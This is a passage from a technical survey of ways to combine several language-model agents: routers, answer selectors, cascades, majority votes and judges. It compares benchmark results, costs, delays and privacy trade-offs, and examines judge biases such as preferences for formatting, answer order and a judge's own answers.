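| *Wavering Oracles* | 7 different models | estimated reliability by subject | 95.3% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 20% |
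| Xiong and colleagues, larger models | 5 different models | majority vote | 85.3% | 86.4% | 95.4% | 10% |
| Xiong and colleagues, smaller models | 5 different models | majority vote | 77.7% | 78.8% | 92.9% | 7% |

Selectors closed more of the gap in the pools from a single model, but this doesn't prove that different models are harder to choose among. The selectors in the first two rows read the responses, while the others relied on votes or past reliability. The starting points also differ, because samples from one model are equally good on average, while a mixed pool has weaker members whose mistakes the selector must avoid just to match the best one. The 15-model vote on Colombian law had the same problem.

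Selection can gain much more when the pool mixes different models. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* reports that an oracle choosing among four different models beat the best of them by 27.8 points on GPQA at the largest budget tested. With Hu's five samples of one model, an oracle gained only 3.03 points on GPQA Diamond. The settings differed, and some of the larger gap comes from lucky guesses, but the oracle gap depends on the pool as well as the questions.

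Cakiroglu and colleagues show how much luck can contribute to the apparent gain from selection. They trained five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices during training. Each version answered each of 240 geometry problems 16 times. A version covered a problem if it got it right in at least 10% of its attempts. Choosing the best version for each problem appeared to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points over the best single version.

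The researchers then shuffled the answers to each problem among the five versions, which removed any real differences between the versions. The gap was still 9.6 points on average. Their test could have missed small differences, but most of the apparent specialisation was due to chance.

Separately built models seem to differ more reliably. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 5,000 questions from each of nine models. An oracle based on single answers scored 82.7%. The score was close to that when the oracle gave a model credit only if most of its ten answers to a question were right.

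A selector chooses after the agents have answered, so it can use a correct answer even if the agent that gave it would get the same question wrong next time. A router chooses an agent beforehand, so it can benefit only from differences between agents that persist across repeated attempts.

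## When is it better to pick the agent before asking?

Routing calls one agent instead of all of them, but it has to choose that agent without the evidence in their answers. Whether this is better than calling them all depends on what the designer already knows about the agents, how much the extra calls cost, and how well a judge could use the answers.

### What a router needs to know

Descriptions of the agents are the easiest information to obtain, but they proved a poor guide in the 2022 test of commercial assistants. Past results are more useful, but they cost more to collect because every agent has to answer the same queries and someone has to grade the answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent $2,772 on calls and grading, plus about 1,000 hours of GPU time, to collect such results for 33 models in *LLMRouterBench*.

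Choosing the right queries to grade reduces the number that need grading. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs nothing from the models except their responses. It starts by treating every model as equally likely to be the best. It then requests the correct answer to the query on which the models most likely to be the best disagree most, and raises the probability of the models whose responses come closest to that answer. On all 23 datasets, it found the best model with fewer labelled queries than any competing method, up to 81.8% fewer. It selects one model for a whole set of queries, and that model is the baseline a router has to beat.

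### One router, step by step

Avengers-Pro balanced accuracy and cost better than the other routers in *LLMRouterBench*, although several of the benchmark's authors also developed the router. Avengers-Pro has no neural network of its own to train.

1. An embedding model converts each past query into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into 64 groups of similar queries.
2. For each group, the router records how accurate each agent was and how much it cost.
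3. When a new query arrives, the router converts it into a vector and finds where it lies among the groups.
4. The router scores each agent by its record on similar queries and calls the one with the highest score.

With quality and cost both on a scale from 0 to 1, the score amounts to

α × quality − (1 − α) × cost

where the designer sets α. Suppose that on arithmetic questions agent A has a quality of 0.90 and a cost of 0.80, and agent B has 0.85 and 0.10. With α at 0.5, A scores 0.05 and B 0.375, so the router calls B. With α at 0.95, A wins by 0.815 to 0.803.

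*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proves that a rule of this form gets the most quality from a fixed budget. The paper writes the rule as quality minus λ times cost, which ranks the agents identically if λ = (1 − α)/α. When two agents tie, the router may need to choose between them at random, in proportions that use up the budget exactly. The proof takes the estimates of quality and cost as given, so a router with poor estimates can follow the rule and still call the wrong agent.

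### What it costs to ask five agents

*LLMRouterBench* put 12,446 queries to a group of large models, at 2025 prices. Dividing its spending on five of them by the number of queries gives these averages. (The benchmark labels its cost figures as dollars per million tokens, but they add up to its total bill for calls, so they must be dollars spent.)

| Agent | Average cost per query |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2 cents |
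| GPT-5 | 3.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.8 cents |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.6 cents |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.2 cents |
| All five | 13.1 cents |

Using a judge costs extra. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Suppose it acts as the judge, the query and instructions take 500 tokens, each response takes another 500, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. Judging all five responses in one call costs 1.4 cents and brings the total, including the five agents, to 14.5 cents, more than four times the price of asking GPT-5 alone. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 20 calls and costs about 24 cents, more than the five agents together. A decision model can avoid most of that expense. At the price measured for Jev, 20 comparisons would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

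The selector also has to wait for the slowest agent before the judge can start. If each of five agents is slow on 5% of queries, independently of the others, at least one will be slow on about 23% of queries (1 − 0.95⁵). That figure would be closer to 5% if the agents slowed down on the same hard queries. On a test of tool use, *LLMRouterBench* estimated response times of 262 seconds for Qwen3-Thinking and 32 seconds for GLM-4.6, even though the two had similar accuracy and cost. A time limit would cap the delay, but the selector would lose any answer that arrived late.

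Asking five agents also discloses the query to each agent's provider. If the judge runs at another company, that company receives the query and all the responses. Each provider may have its own rules about how long it keeps queries and who can read them. For a patient's notes or an unsigned contract, a single provider with a suitable agreement may be the only acceptable choice, even if a larger pool would be more accurate. A router sends each query to only one agent, but it is likely to use several over many queries, so every agent it can choose needs such an agreement. The router also receives every query, so it should run somewhere equally private.

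### How close routers come to the oracle

The best routers in recent benchmarks beat the best single model by a few points but remain far below the oracle. The first two rows below come from *LLMRouterBench*. The third comes from *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026), which tested models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on science, common sense, arithmetic and general knowledge.

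| Pool | Best single model | Best router | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 large models | 65.96% | 68.58% | 85.66% | 13% |
| 20 models of about 7–9 billion parameters | 68.01% | 71.94% | 91.64% | 17% |
| 8 smaller models | 69.9% | 71.9% | 92.0% | 9% |

The third row uses a stricter reference, the best model for each subject instead of one model for everything. Both routers in the first two rows score lower than this reference. Choosing the best model for each dataset would have given a score of 69.16% with the large models and 73.10% with the smaller ones, but the researchers could identify those models only after seeing the results.

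This suggests that the routers mostly recognise the type of task. The large pool's best single model was GPT-5, and Avengers-Pro beat it on only three of the ten datasets: software repair, short factual questions and open-ended instructions. It scored slightly lower on the other seven. A company whose queries are all of one type would therefore gain little from such a router. It might still save money, since a cheaper setting of Avengers-Pro scored 66.21% and cost 30% less than GPT-5.

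Some routers did much worse. The commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, averaged 49.67% on the nine datasets it could attempt. GPT-5, which was in OpenRouter's pool, averaged 65.56% on the same nine.

The lead in the third row is also uncertain. In each subject, the best router answered only three to eight more questions correctly than the best model did, out of 200 or 300. After allowing for the number of routers and models they compared, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that the true gain was zero. They did establish that their routers had not closed the whole oracle gap.

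More elaborate routers have done little to change this. *The Routing Plateau* compared 21 methods on five benchmarks. One of the simplest, which calls whichever agent did best on the most similar past queries, came within 0.4 points of the best method on every benchmark. The highest-scoring routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Eight routers gained an average of 1.24 points in accuracy from 13 times as much training data, a larger embedding model and further training of that model.

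Luck inflates the usual oracle figures, as *The Capability Frontier* (2026) also points out, but it explains only a small part of the gap. About 93% of the gap remained in the ten-answer test in *The Routing Plateau*.

### What the query reveals and what the answers reveal

Shihab and colleagues give an exact limit on routing accuracy. The best possible router sends each query to the agent most likely to be right, given everything the router can observe beforehand. Its accuracy is the chosen agent's chance of being right, averaged over all queries. Training cannot raise a router's accuracy above this limit unless the router gets new information.

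A router's accuracy has a low limit when agents cover the same subject. Suppose two agents are each right on 60% of weather queries, independently, and the wording of a query gives no clue about which agent will be right. Every router then scores 60%. Both agents are right on 36% of the queries and exactly one is right on 48%, so an oracle that always picks a right answer when there is one scores 84%. A judge that picks the right answer in 80% of the split cases scores 74.4%. If the judge only guesses, the system still scores 60%, at twice the price of one agent.

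Real routers do worst on queries that only a few models can answer. In *The Routing Plateau*, these queries made up 8.5–43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53–81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. The routers kept choosing the models that were strongest overall, even though the correct answers to these queries were spread more evenly across the pool.

Small changes in wording can also send a query to a different agent. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) studied routers that choose between a strong and a weak model. Adding mathematical or programming keywords to queries about other subjects sent them to the strong model 98% of the time on average, which wastes money if the task is no harder. *OrcaRouter* (2026) traces a similar weakness to close scores. A paraphrase shifts the query's vector slightly, and a different agent then scores highest. When two agents score within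 0.02 of each other, the paper's router picks the one with the better average record. Switching between equally good agents need not lower accuracy, but users who rephrase a question may get a different answer.

Reading the answers solves these problems only if you can recognise the right one. In the test by Shihab and colleagues, a majority vote among all eight models averaged 66.1%, and a program that checked the answers averaged 68.8%. Both scored lower than the best router (71.9%) and using the best model for each subject (69.9%), even though they called eight times as many models.

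This is the opposite of the 2022 result, in which the selector beat the best router by almost 22 points with 19 assistants. The results probably differ because the agents made different kinds of mistakes. An assistant that cannot look up a flight often says it cannot help or reads out something irrelevant, and a selector can learn to spot both. Three of the four subjects in the newer test were multiple-choice, where a wrong letter looks the same as a right one. The newer models also all received the same questions and had no private information, such as a car's fuel level.

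### Shortlists

A system can use information about the agents to drop most of them, then have a judge choose among the answers from the rest. If a router kept only GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 from the five agents above, the calls would cost 4.9 cents instead of 13.1. The chance of waiting for a slow agent would fall from 23% to about 10%, and a judge that compares every pair in both orders would make two comparisons instead of 20. A router that scores every agent can produce a shortlist for each query by keeping the two or three agents with the highest scores.

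A simpler system uses the same shortlist for every query of one type. The most accurate agents may be a poor team if they fail on the same questions, so *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) also favors models that make different mistakes. It picked teams of three from 11 small models and combined their answers with a trained rule. On seven multiple-choice tests, its teams averaged 75.52%, compared with 74.72% for the three most accurate models and 71.94% for three chosen at random, so choosing by accuracy alone provided most of the gain over random selection. Part of the method needs the models' probabilities, but a record of right and wrong answers is enough to measure how often two black-box agents fail together.

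Even with a good shortlist, a system still needs a reliable way to choose among the answers. For each subject, Shihab and colleagues took the best model, added the two that were most often right when it was wrong, and returned the answer with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose by 6 points on common-sense questions, did not change on general knowledge, and fell by 11 points on arithmetic. On 13% of the arithmetic problems, the main model was wrong and one of the added models was right, but confidence was a poor guide to the correct answer. Running the three models one after another took 2.5 to 4.7 times as long as running the best one alone.

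### Cascades

FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early cascade. It tries the models from cheapest to most expensive, scores each answer with a trained model, and stops once a score passes a fixed threshold.

FrugalGPT now mainly serves as a baseline. In *LLMRouterBench*, FrugalGPT queried Qwen3-235B first and GPT-5 second, and scored 59.71% at 47% of GPT-5's cost. Avengers-Pro scored 63.05% at 44% of GPT-5's cost.

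A fixed threshold considers only the current answer, but replacing a poor answer isn't worthwhile if the next agent is unlikely to do better or costs too much. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore make a new routing decision at each step, using updated estimates of quality and cost to choose whether to stop or continue.

In one example, the first model gives a long answer with only 30% confidence. The system now estimates a quality of 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, with costs of 1 and 2. Stopping is worth 0.3 − λ, where λ is the weight on cost. Calling the second model is worth 0.6 − 3λ, since the system pays for both. If λ is 1, the values are −0.7 and −2.4, so the system stops. If λ is 0.1, they are 0.2 and 0.3, so it calls the second model.

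The combined method, cascade routing, drops the fixed order. It can start with any model, skip some, and return to a cheaper one if an expensive model's answer is poor. The researchers compared the methods by average quality over a range of budgets.

| Method | Software repair, 10 models | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with fixed thresholds | 38.5 | 47.0 |
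| Improved cascade | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Cascade routing | 54.1 | 58.2 |

The two columns differ in when good information became available. For software repair, the query gave little indication of which model would succeed, but the system could run the benchmark's own tests on each answer. Those tests also decide the official result, so a real system would do worse. For mathematics and programming, the models were specialists, and the router received the name of the benchmark each question came from. The answers added so little information that cascade routing only matched plain routing. When the system could not predict quality well either before or after seeing the answer, cascade routing beat the alternatives by at most about 1.2 points.

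### Choosing a method

Asking every agent is worthwhile if

g × V > C

where g is the gain in accuracy over routing, V is the value of replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and C is the extra cost per query. For the five agents above with a judge that reads all the responses at once, C is 11.2 cents compared with sending the query to GPT-5. If selection adds 3 points of accuracy, each extra correct answer costs $3.73. If it adds 1 point, each costs $11.20. Few casual questions justify that, but a fix to a payment system might. The designer has to measure g on graded queries, because it can be negative, as it was for the judges that Hu tested on GPQA Diamond. In that case, high stakes are a reason not to select.

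Routing is better when the designer has good records of the agents and can tell from the query which one is likely to be strongest, as when some are better at mathematics and others at programming. Selecting among answers suits agents whose strengths overlap, or that the designer knows little about, provided that the judge can check the answers against tests, documents or visible signs of failure. If those checks cost little, a cascade can often stop after the first agent. If the records and the judge are both good but each call is expensive, querying a shortlist of two or three agents keeps much of the benefit of selection for less money. If the designer has neither good records nor a reliable judge, they should grade the agents on a sample of queries and send everything to the best one.

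## Can agents be added or replaced without retraining?

The score S(Q, r) uses no information about particular agents, so a designer can add a new agent and score its responses from the first one. If a provider improves an agent, that agent's responses should win more often without any change to the selector. Clarke and colleagues therefore write that a system can "seamlessly add or remove an agent".

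The evidence for MARS is that it scored higher with 19 agents than with 4. But it was trained and tested on the same 19 agents, so it was never tested on an unfamiliar one.

A trained scorer can depend on particular agents even though its formula doesn't include them. Adasa declined the Alhambra weather question with "Out of scope!", and MARS could have learned that this phrase signals a failure. A new agent that declines in different wording would not give the same signal. MARS could also have learned to distrust Alexa's opening, "here's something I found on the web", even when a correct answer follows it.

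A fair test would be to train the selector on every agent except one, add that agent to the pool, and compare three accuracy figures: the selector without the new agent, the same selector with it, and a selector retrained on the full pool. The difference between the first two shows what the new agent contributes, and the difference between the last two shows how much accuracy is lost by not retraining.

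### Scorers and unfamiliar agents

Kotte (2026) ran part of this test in *PromptPort*. Six open models each read a sentence about a photograph and filled in six fields, such as the camera, lens and aperture. A small trained scorer read the sentence and a model's output, then estimated the chance that each field was right. The system could combine fields from different models.

In Kotte's tests, the system kept most of its advantage over the best single model when the pool included models that the scorer had not been trained on. With a scorer trained on all six models, the system had an F1 score of 0.890, compared with 0.745 for the best single model. (F1 combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of right values that the system finds.) When Kotte left Phi-3 and StableLM out of the scorer's training but kept them in the pool, the score was 0.874. Leaving out Gemma-9B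 and Qwen-7B instead gave 0.884.

The task was unusually favourable, though, because a program first converted every output to the same format, which removed most differences in style, and the scorer could check most values against the sentence. The system also starts from the best single model's values, so it requires some knowledge of the agents. Kotte does not report a score for the four familiar models alone, which would show whether the two unfamiliar ones helped.

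A scorer's design affects how much it relies on wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares ordinary (explicit) reward models with implicit ones, which calculate the score from the probabilities a language model assigns to the response's words. In a controlled test, the explicit models handled paraphrased responses perfectly, while the implicit ones generalised less well.

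Checks written as code may also carry over to new agents. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learned such checks from GPT-4.1's outputs and applied them to outputs from other models. The checks often still worked, but the results varied more.

### Judges and newer models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well trained judges evaluate responses from newer, stronger models. They trained three language models as judges, using three training methods. Each judge learned from either older or newer models' responses to difficult mathematics problems, then chose between a correct and an incorrect response to new problems. A judge scored only if it picked the correct response whichever of the two was shown first, so random guessing would score 25%. The results are averaged over all the judges and training methods.

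| Judge's training | Older models' responses | Newer models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Older models' responses | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Newer models' responses | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Judges trained on older models' responses scored 3.6 points lower on newer models' responses. Untrained judges also scored 3.5 points lower, so the newer responses were probably just harder to judge. Retraining still raised scores by 4.1 points on newer models' responses, but lowered them by 1.1 points on older models' responses. On multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, it raised scores on newer models' responses by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

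An outdated judge still beat an untrained one by about 19 points on the newer responses. However, both responses in each pair came from the same model, so the test shows how well a judge spots a new model's mistakes, but not whether it compares a new agent fairly with familiar ones.

Judges trained and tested on older models also did 4.6 points worse on new problems than on problems from their training. Adding an agent that covers a new subject may therefore make a trained scorer less accurate, because both the responses and the questions are unfamiliar.

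### What each method needs

| Method | To add an agent | To remove an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | nothing | nothing |
| Reward model or trained ranker | nothing at first, but possibly retraining if it misjudges the new responses | nothing |
| Majority vote | nothing | nothing |
| Reliability-weighted vote | an estimate of the agent's reliability | new estimates, if the old ones came from agreement among the agents |
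| Router using past results | graded answers from the agent | deleting its record |
| Router using descriptions | a description of the agent | deleting its description |

Some routers also need retraining. The RoBERTa router in the 2022 study, for example, could choose only from the fixed list of agents it had learned.

Removing an agent may require no work but still reduce accuracy. For example, removing the banking agent would leave the selector with only refusals and irrelevant replies to a question about an account balance.

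### Routers for unseen models

Some recent routers can use a new model from a description of it. *Router-R1* (2025) added two unseen models this way, and its results improved slightly without retraining. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) tested a harder case by replacing the three models its router used most, including GPT-5. Without retraining, the router used the replacements for 98% of queries, but it was worse at choosing when to use each one and scored 54.0%, compared with 60.6% after retraining.

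Graded answers give a router more information about new agents. *R2-Router* (2026) expanded a pool from six models to eleven by profiling the new ones from their errors on validation questions. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (Lai and Ye, 2026) trained a router on 1.73 million results from many different pools. The router receives example queries with each model's score and relative cost, but not the models' names. It can use a new model when given a few such examples, without any change to its parameters.

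Lai and Ye tested this on questions about images, treating each of nine models in turn as the new one. With eight graded answers from the new model, their router beat competing methods refitted to the same data. With 16, it also did better than it had without the new model. They do not consider it reliable with only one graded answer or none.

The router scored only slightly higher than a much simpler rule, which was to always use the model with the best average on the graded answers. With eight graded answers per model, the router scored 73.2% and the simpler rule scored 70.7%. With 64 graded answers per model, the router's lead shrank from 2.6 points to 0.6.

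### How a new agent can lower accuracy

Adding near-copies of an agent can make a majority vote less accurate. In the earlier voting example, three independent agents were each right on 70% of yes/no questions, and their majority vote was right on 78.4%. Suppose the designer adds two agents that run on the same model as agent A, one of the original three, and always give the same answer as A. A and its copies now hold three of the five votes, so the system always returns A's answer and accuracy falls to 70%. Two independent agents with the same 70% accuracy would have raised it to 83.7%. Adding just one copy of A lowers accuracy to 74.2% if the system breaks ties at random.

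Agents with different product names can still be near-copies, since most commercial agents run on models from a few families. A selector that scores each response separately is less affected by copies, because identical responses get the same score however many there are. But if the agents also judge one another, as in LLM-PeerReview, a copy adds a second judge that misses the same errors.

Weak agents cause a different problem, because their wrong answers are sometimes chosen. An agent that says "Out of scope!" when it can't help does little harm, but one that gives a plausible wrong answer to everything is a risk. The voting rates measured in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* suggest a rough limit for pairs. Adding a weaker agent to a stronger one helps only if the gap in their accuracy is less than about 1.05 times the weaker agent's rescue set, the share of all questions that it gets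 right and the stronger agent gets wrong. If the gap is 10 points, the rescue set must be at least about 9.5% of all questions. This limit applies only to that study's 60:40 vote.

If a new agent solves a problem in a way that the judge can't follow, the judge may also prefer a familiar wrong answer. A weak judge may understand very little. Singh and colleagues found that, without training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8% on newer models' responses, when guessing would score about 25%. This is only indirect evidence, since the judge never had to compare a strong agent with a weak one. A designer who adds a much stronger agent should check how often the selector rejects its correct answers. If this happens often, using the new agent alone may work better.

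### Which agent to add

The most accurate agent available may fail on the same questions as the current ones. *Which Models Work Well Together?* measures this overlap with a statistic called Yule's Q. For two models, let a be the number of questions both get right, b the number both get wrong, and c and d the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right. Then

Q = (ab − cd) / (ab + cd)

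Q is 0 if the models succeed independently, and 1 if one of them never succeeds where the other fails. If two models are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20, and each is the only one right on another 10, Q is (1,200 − 100) / (1,200 + 100), or about 0.85.

The study also measures how differently the models spread their probabilities over the answer options, and puts accuracy and both measures of difference on comparable scales. Accuracy gets a weight of 1, difference in errors 0.13 and difference in probabilities 0.05. Accuracy therefore counts most, and on four of the seven main tests the method picked the three most accurate models. On the other three, it replaced one of them with a model less similar to the others, which raised accuracy by an average of 1.87 points. The swaps helped because the strongest models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 2, tended to be the most alike. On six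 further tests, the average gain over choosing by accuracy alone was only 0.31 points.

Choosing the most unusual model can backfire, because weak models make unusual mistakes. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to pick a team of four from pools of 10 and 32 models. Some of these methods guard against this problem by starting with the two most accurate models, then adding the ones that differ most from those already chosen.

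No simple rule performed best in every case. In one test, the pool consisted of ten versions of one small model, each trained on different instructions, and LLM-Blender ranked the team's answers and merged the best ones. These are its scores on mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and programming (MBPP).

| Team | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no team | 65.6% | 59.3% | 47.0% |
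| Four random models | 59.8% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| Four most accurate models | 73.9% | 51.9% | 47.0% |
| Four with the most different descriptions | 48.5% | 62.1% | 57.5% |

Of these teams, those made up of the most accurate models did best on mathematics but worse than a single model on TruthfulQA. Teams of models with different descriptions did well on the other two tests but badly on mathematics. Cao and colleagues recommend choosing models by their measured abilities and behaviour. Since the results vary so much by task, the safest check is to run the actual selector on a few hundred graded queries, with and without the new agent.

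### Noticing a silent change

When a provider changes an agent without notice, a selector or router may need new estimates or a different pool of agents, so the designer has to detect the change.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, the share of responses rejected, and disagreement among the systems that check the responses. The designer of a pool can record these figures for each agent, along with how often it wins, declines to answer or agrees with the others. If an agent usually wins 40% of 1,000 weekly queries, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 1.5 points, so a fall to 33% is worth investigating.

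The cause could be a change in what users ask, so the system should also send every agent the same test queries at regular intervals. A classifier that identifies which model wrote a response, like the one Cao and colleagues used, could also help. If it suddenly stops recognising an agent's responses, the provider may have replaced the model, even if accuracy has not changed.

The judge may also be a hosted model that its provider can change without notice. To check for this, the designer can keep some old responses and have the judge rescore them from time to time. If those scores shift, the judge has changed. If they stay the same but one agent's new responses to the test queries score differently, the agent has probably changed.

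## Why do selectors pick wrong answers?

A selector can reject a correct answer even when the pool of answers stays the same. Suppose a user asks when a pharmacy closes. One agent correctly answers that the pharmacy's website lists 4 p.m., but adds that holiday hours may differ. Another returns a neat table of opening hours that wrongly gives the closing time as 6 p.m. A judge that doesn't know the closing time can compare only the text of the two answers, so it may choose the table because it looks better.

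### Format, length and confidence

A style bias works like a bonus added to an answer's score. If the correct answer deserves 1.0 and the wrong one 0.7, a 0.5 bonus for good formatting raises the wrong answer to 1.2, and the selector picks it. The bonus makes no difference if both answers have the same formatting, or if one is better by more than 0.5, so the bias mostly matters when the answers are close in quality.

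*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this with pairs of responses that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. With no ties, a score of 0.76 means that the formatted version won 88% of the time. In the length test, one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. The last two columns give accuracy on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse response is superficially appealing.

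| Judge | Bias for formatting | Bias for length | LLMBar, simple prompt | LLMBar, step-by-step analysis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 73.4% | 76.4% |

Readability doesn't seem to explain the preference for formatting. In a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The preference for longer answers was less consistent, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. These judges are older models, though, and elaborate writing seldom misled the newer GPT-6 Astra in the test by Li and colleagues.

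Judges can also score well on a benchmark by following a cue that usually matches the right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges of answers about images, which tend to prefer the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers made it the wrong choice in 50% of the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance. A program that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the first set and 50% on the second.

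The evidence on confidence is mixed. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared judges' preferences with traits of the responses. The more assertive response won 64.9% of the time, the better formatted one 61.2% and the wordier one 58.7%. But responses that acknowledged their limitations more also won 58.5% of the time, so judges don't simply penalize hesitation. Some of the preference for assertive responses may not be bias, since good answers may also be more assertive. The effect of length can be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five responses at a time, and the longer response ranked higher in 53.7% of the comparisons.

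Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict is the best-tested remedy. It cut the formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. On LLMBar, only Claude's 13-point gain was statistically significant. Soumik also recommends converting all responses to the same format before judging, but did not test this. Neither remedy reliably reduces the bias for length.

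### The order of the responses

A judge's verdict is inconsistent if swapping the order of two responses changes which one the judge prefers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for the small model Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B.

Some flips come from a steady preference for one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on one pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, with 68 pairs for the second position and 38 for the first.

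Other flips occur because the judge can barely tell the responses apart. Soumik found almost no position bias when the two responses were identical, yet several of the same judges changed their verdicts when two different responses were swapped. A few flips are noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated identical comparisons with the judge's randomness setting at zero, and one judge's verdicts still changed about 2.9% of the time.

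A judge's verdict is less likely to be right if it flips when the two answers swap positions. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 60–69% of the time. When the verdict flipped, the judge's original choice was right 47–51% of the time, about the same as chance.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, as LLM-PeerReview does with its triples. This alone does not make the judge more accurate. Suppose a judge is right on 62% of pairs in one order and 58% in the other. If the system accepts verdicts that agree and picks at random when they differ, it will be right on 60%, the average of the two. The second call removes any advantage for a position and shows which verdicts are unreliable. To gain accuracy, the system has to treat pairs with conflicting verdicts differently, for instance by sending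 them to a stronger judge or keeping the reference agent's answer.

The measured effect of this remedy depends on how a test treats ties. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed. On MT-Bench, where human raters could also declare a tie, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where every pair has a better response and a tie counts as wrong, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0%. Adding a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning made the judge more consistent. Claude's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with human raters rose to 69.5%, compared with 58.0% for a simple prompt in one order.

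Scoring responses separately avoids this problem, but the order of the scoring rubric can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that rearranging a judge's rubric changed the top-ranked response on 15–41% of prompts. The paper recommends shuffling the rubric at random, although correcting the bias did not always bring scores much closer to human ratings.

### When the judge wrote one of the answers

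A model can both write candidate answers and judge them, as all four models do in LLM-PeerReview. A judge may favour text that it would have been likely to write, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that link self-preference to this familiarity.

A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its marks for its own work and its marks for other models' work, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work among the best. The researchers found no remaining sign of self-preference after they allowed for quality and left out two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by subtracting an independent estimate of each response's quality from the judge's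 mark.

Weak judging can also look like self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that the judge had failed and measured the probability that it chose its own wrong answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

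Across 37,448 comparisons, the study found 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, though some large models still showed a clear effect. The figures below for other models' answers are calculated from the study's published totals and differences.

| Judge and questions it failed | Chose its own wrong answer | Chose another model's wrong answer | Self-preference (points) |
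|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, programming | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, academic subjects | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, programming | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, academic subjects | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

Each row covers only 20 to 63 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Asking judges to reason first reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in others, particularly for Qwen models.

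Choosing a judge from another model family works better. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, with judges that accepted or rejected one answer at a time. They measured the benefit as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the agent alone. If the judge instead accepts 70% of the wrong answers, or 28, only 66% of accepted answers are right and the gain falls to 6 points.

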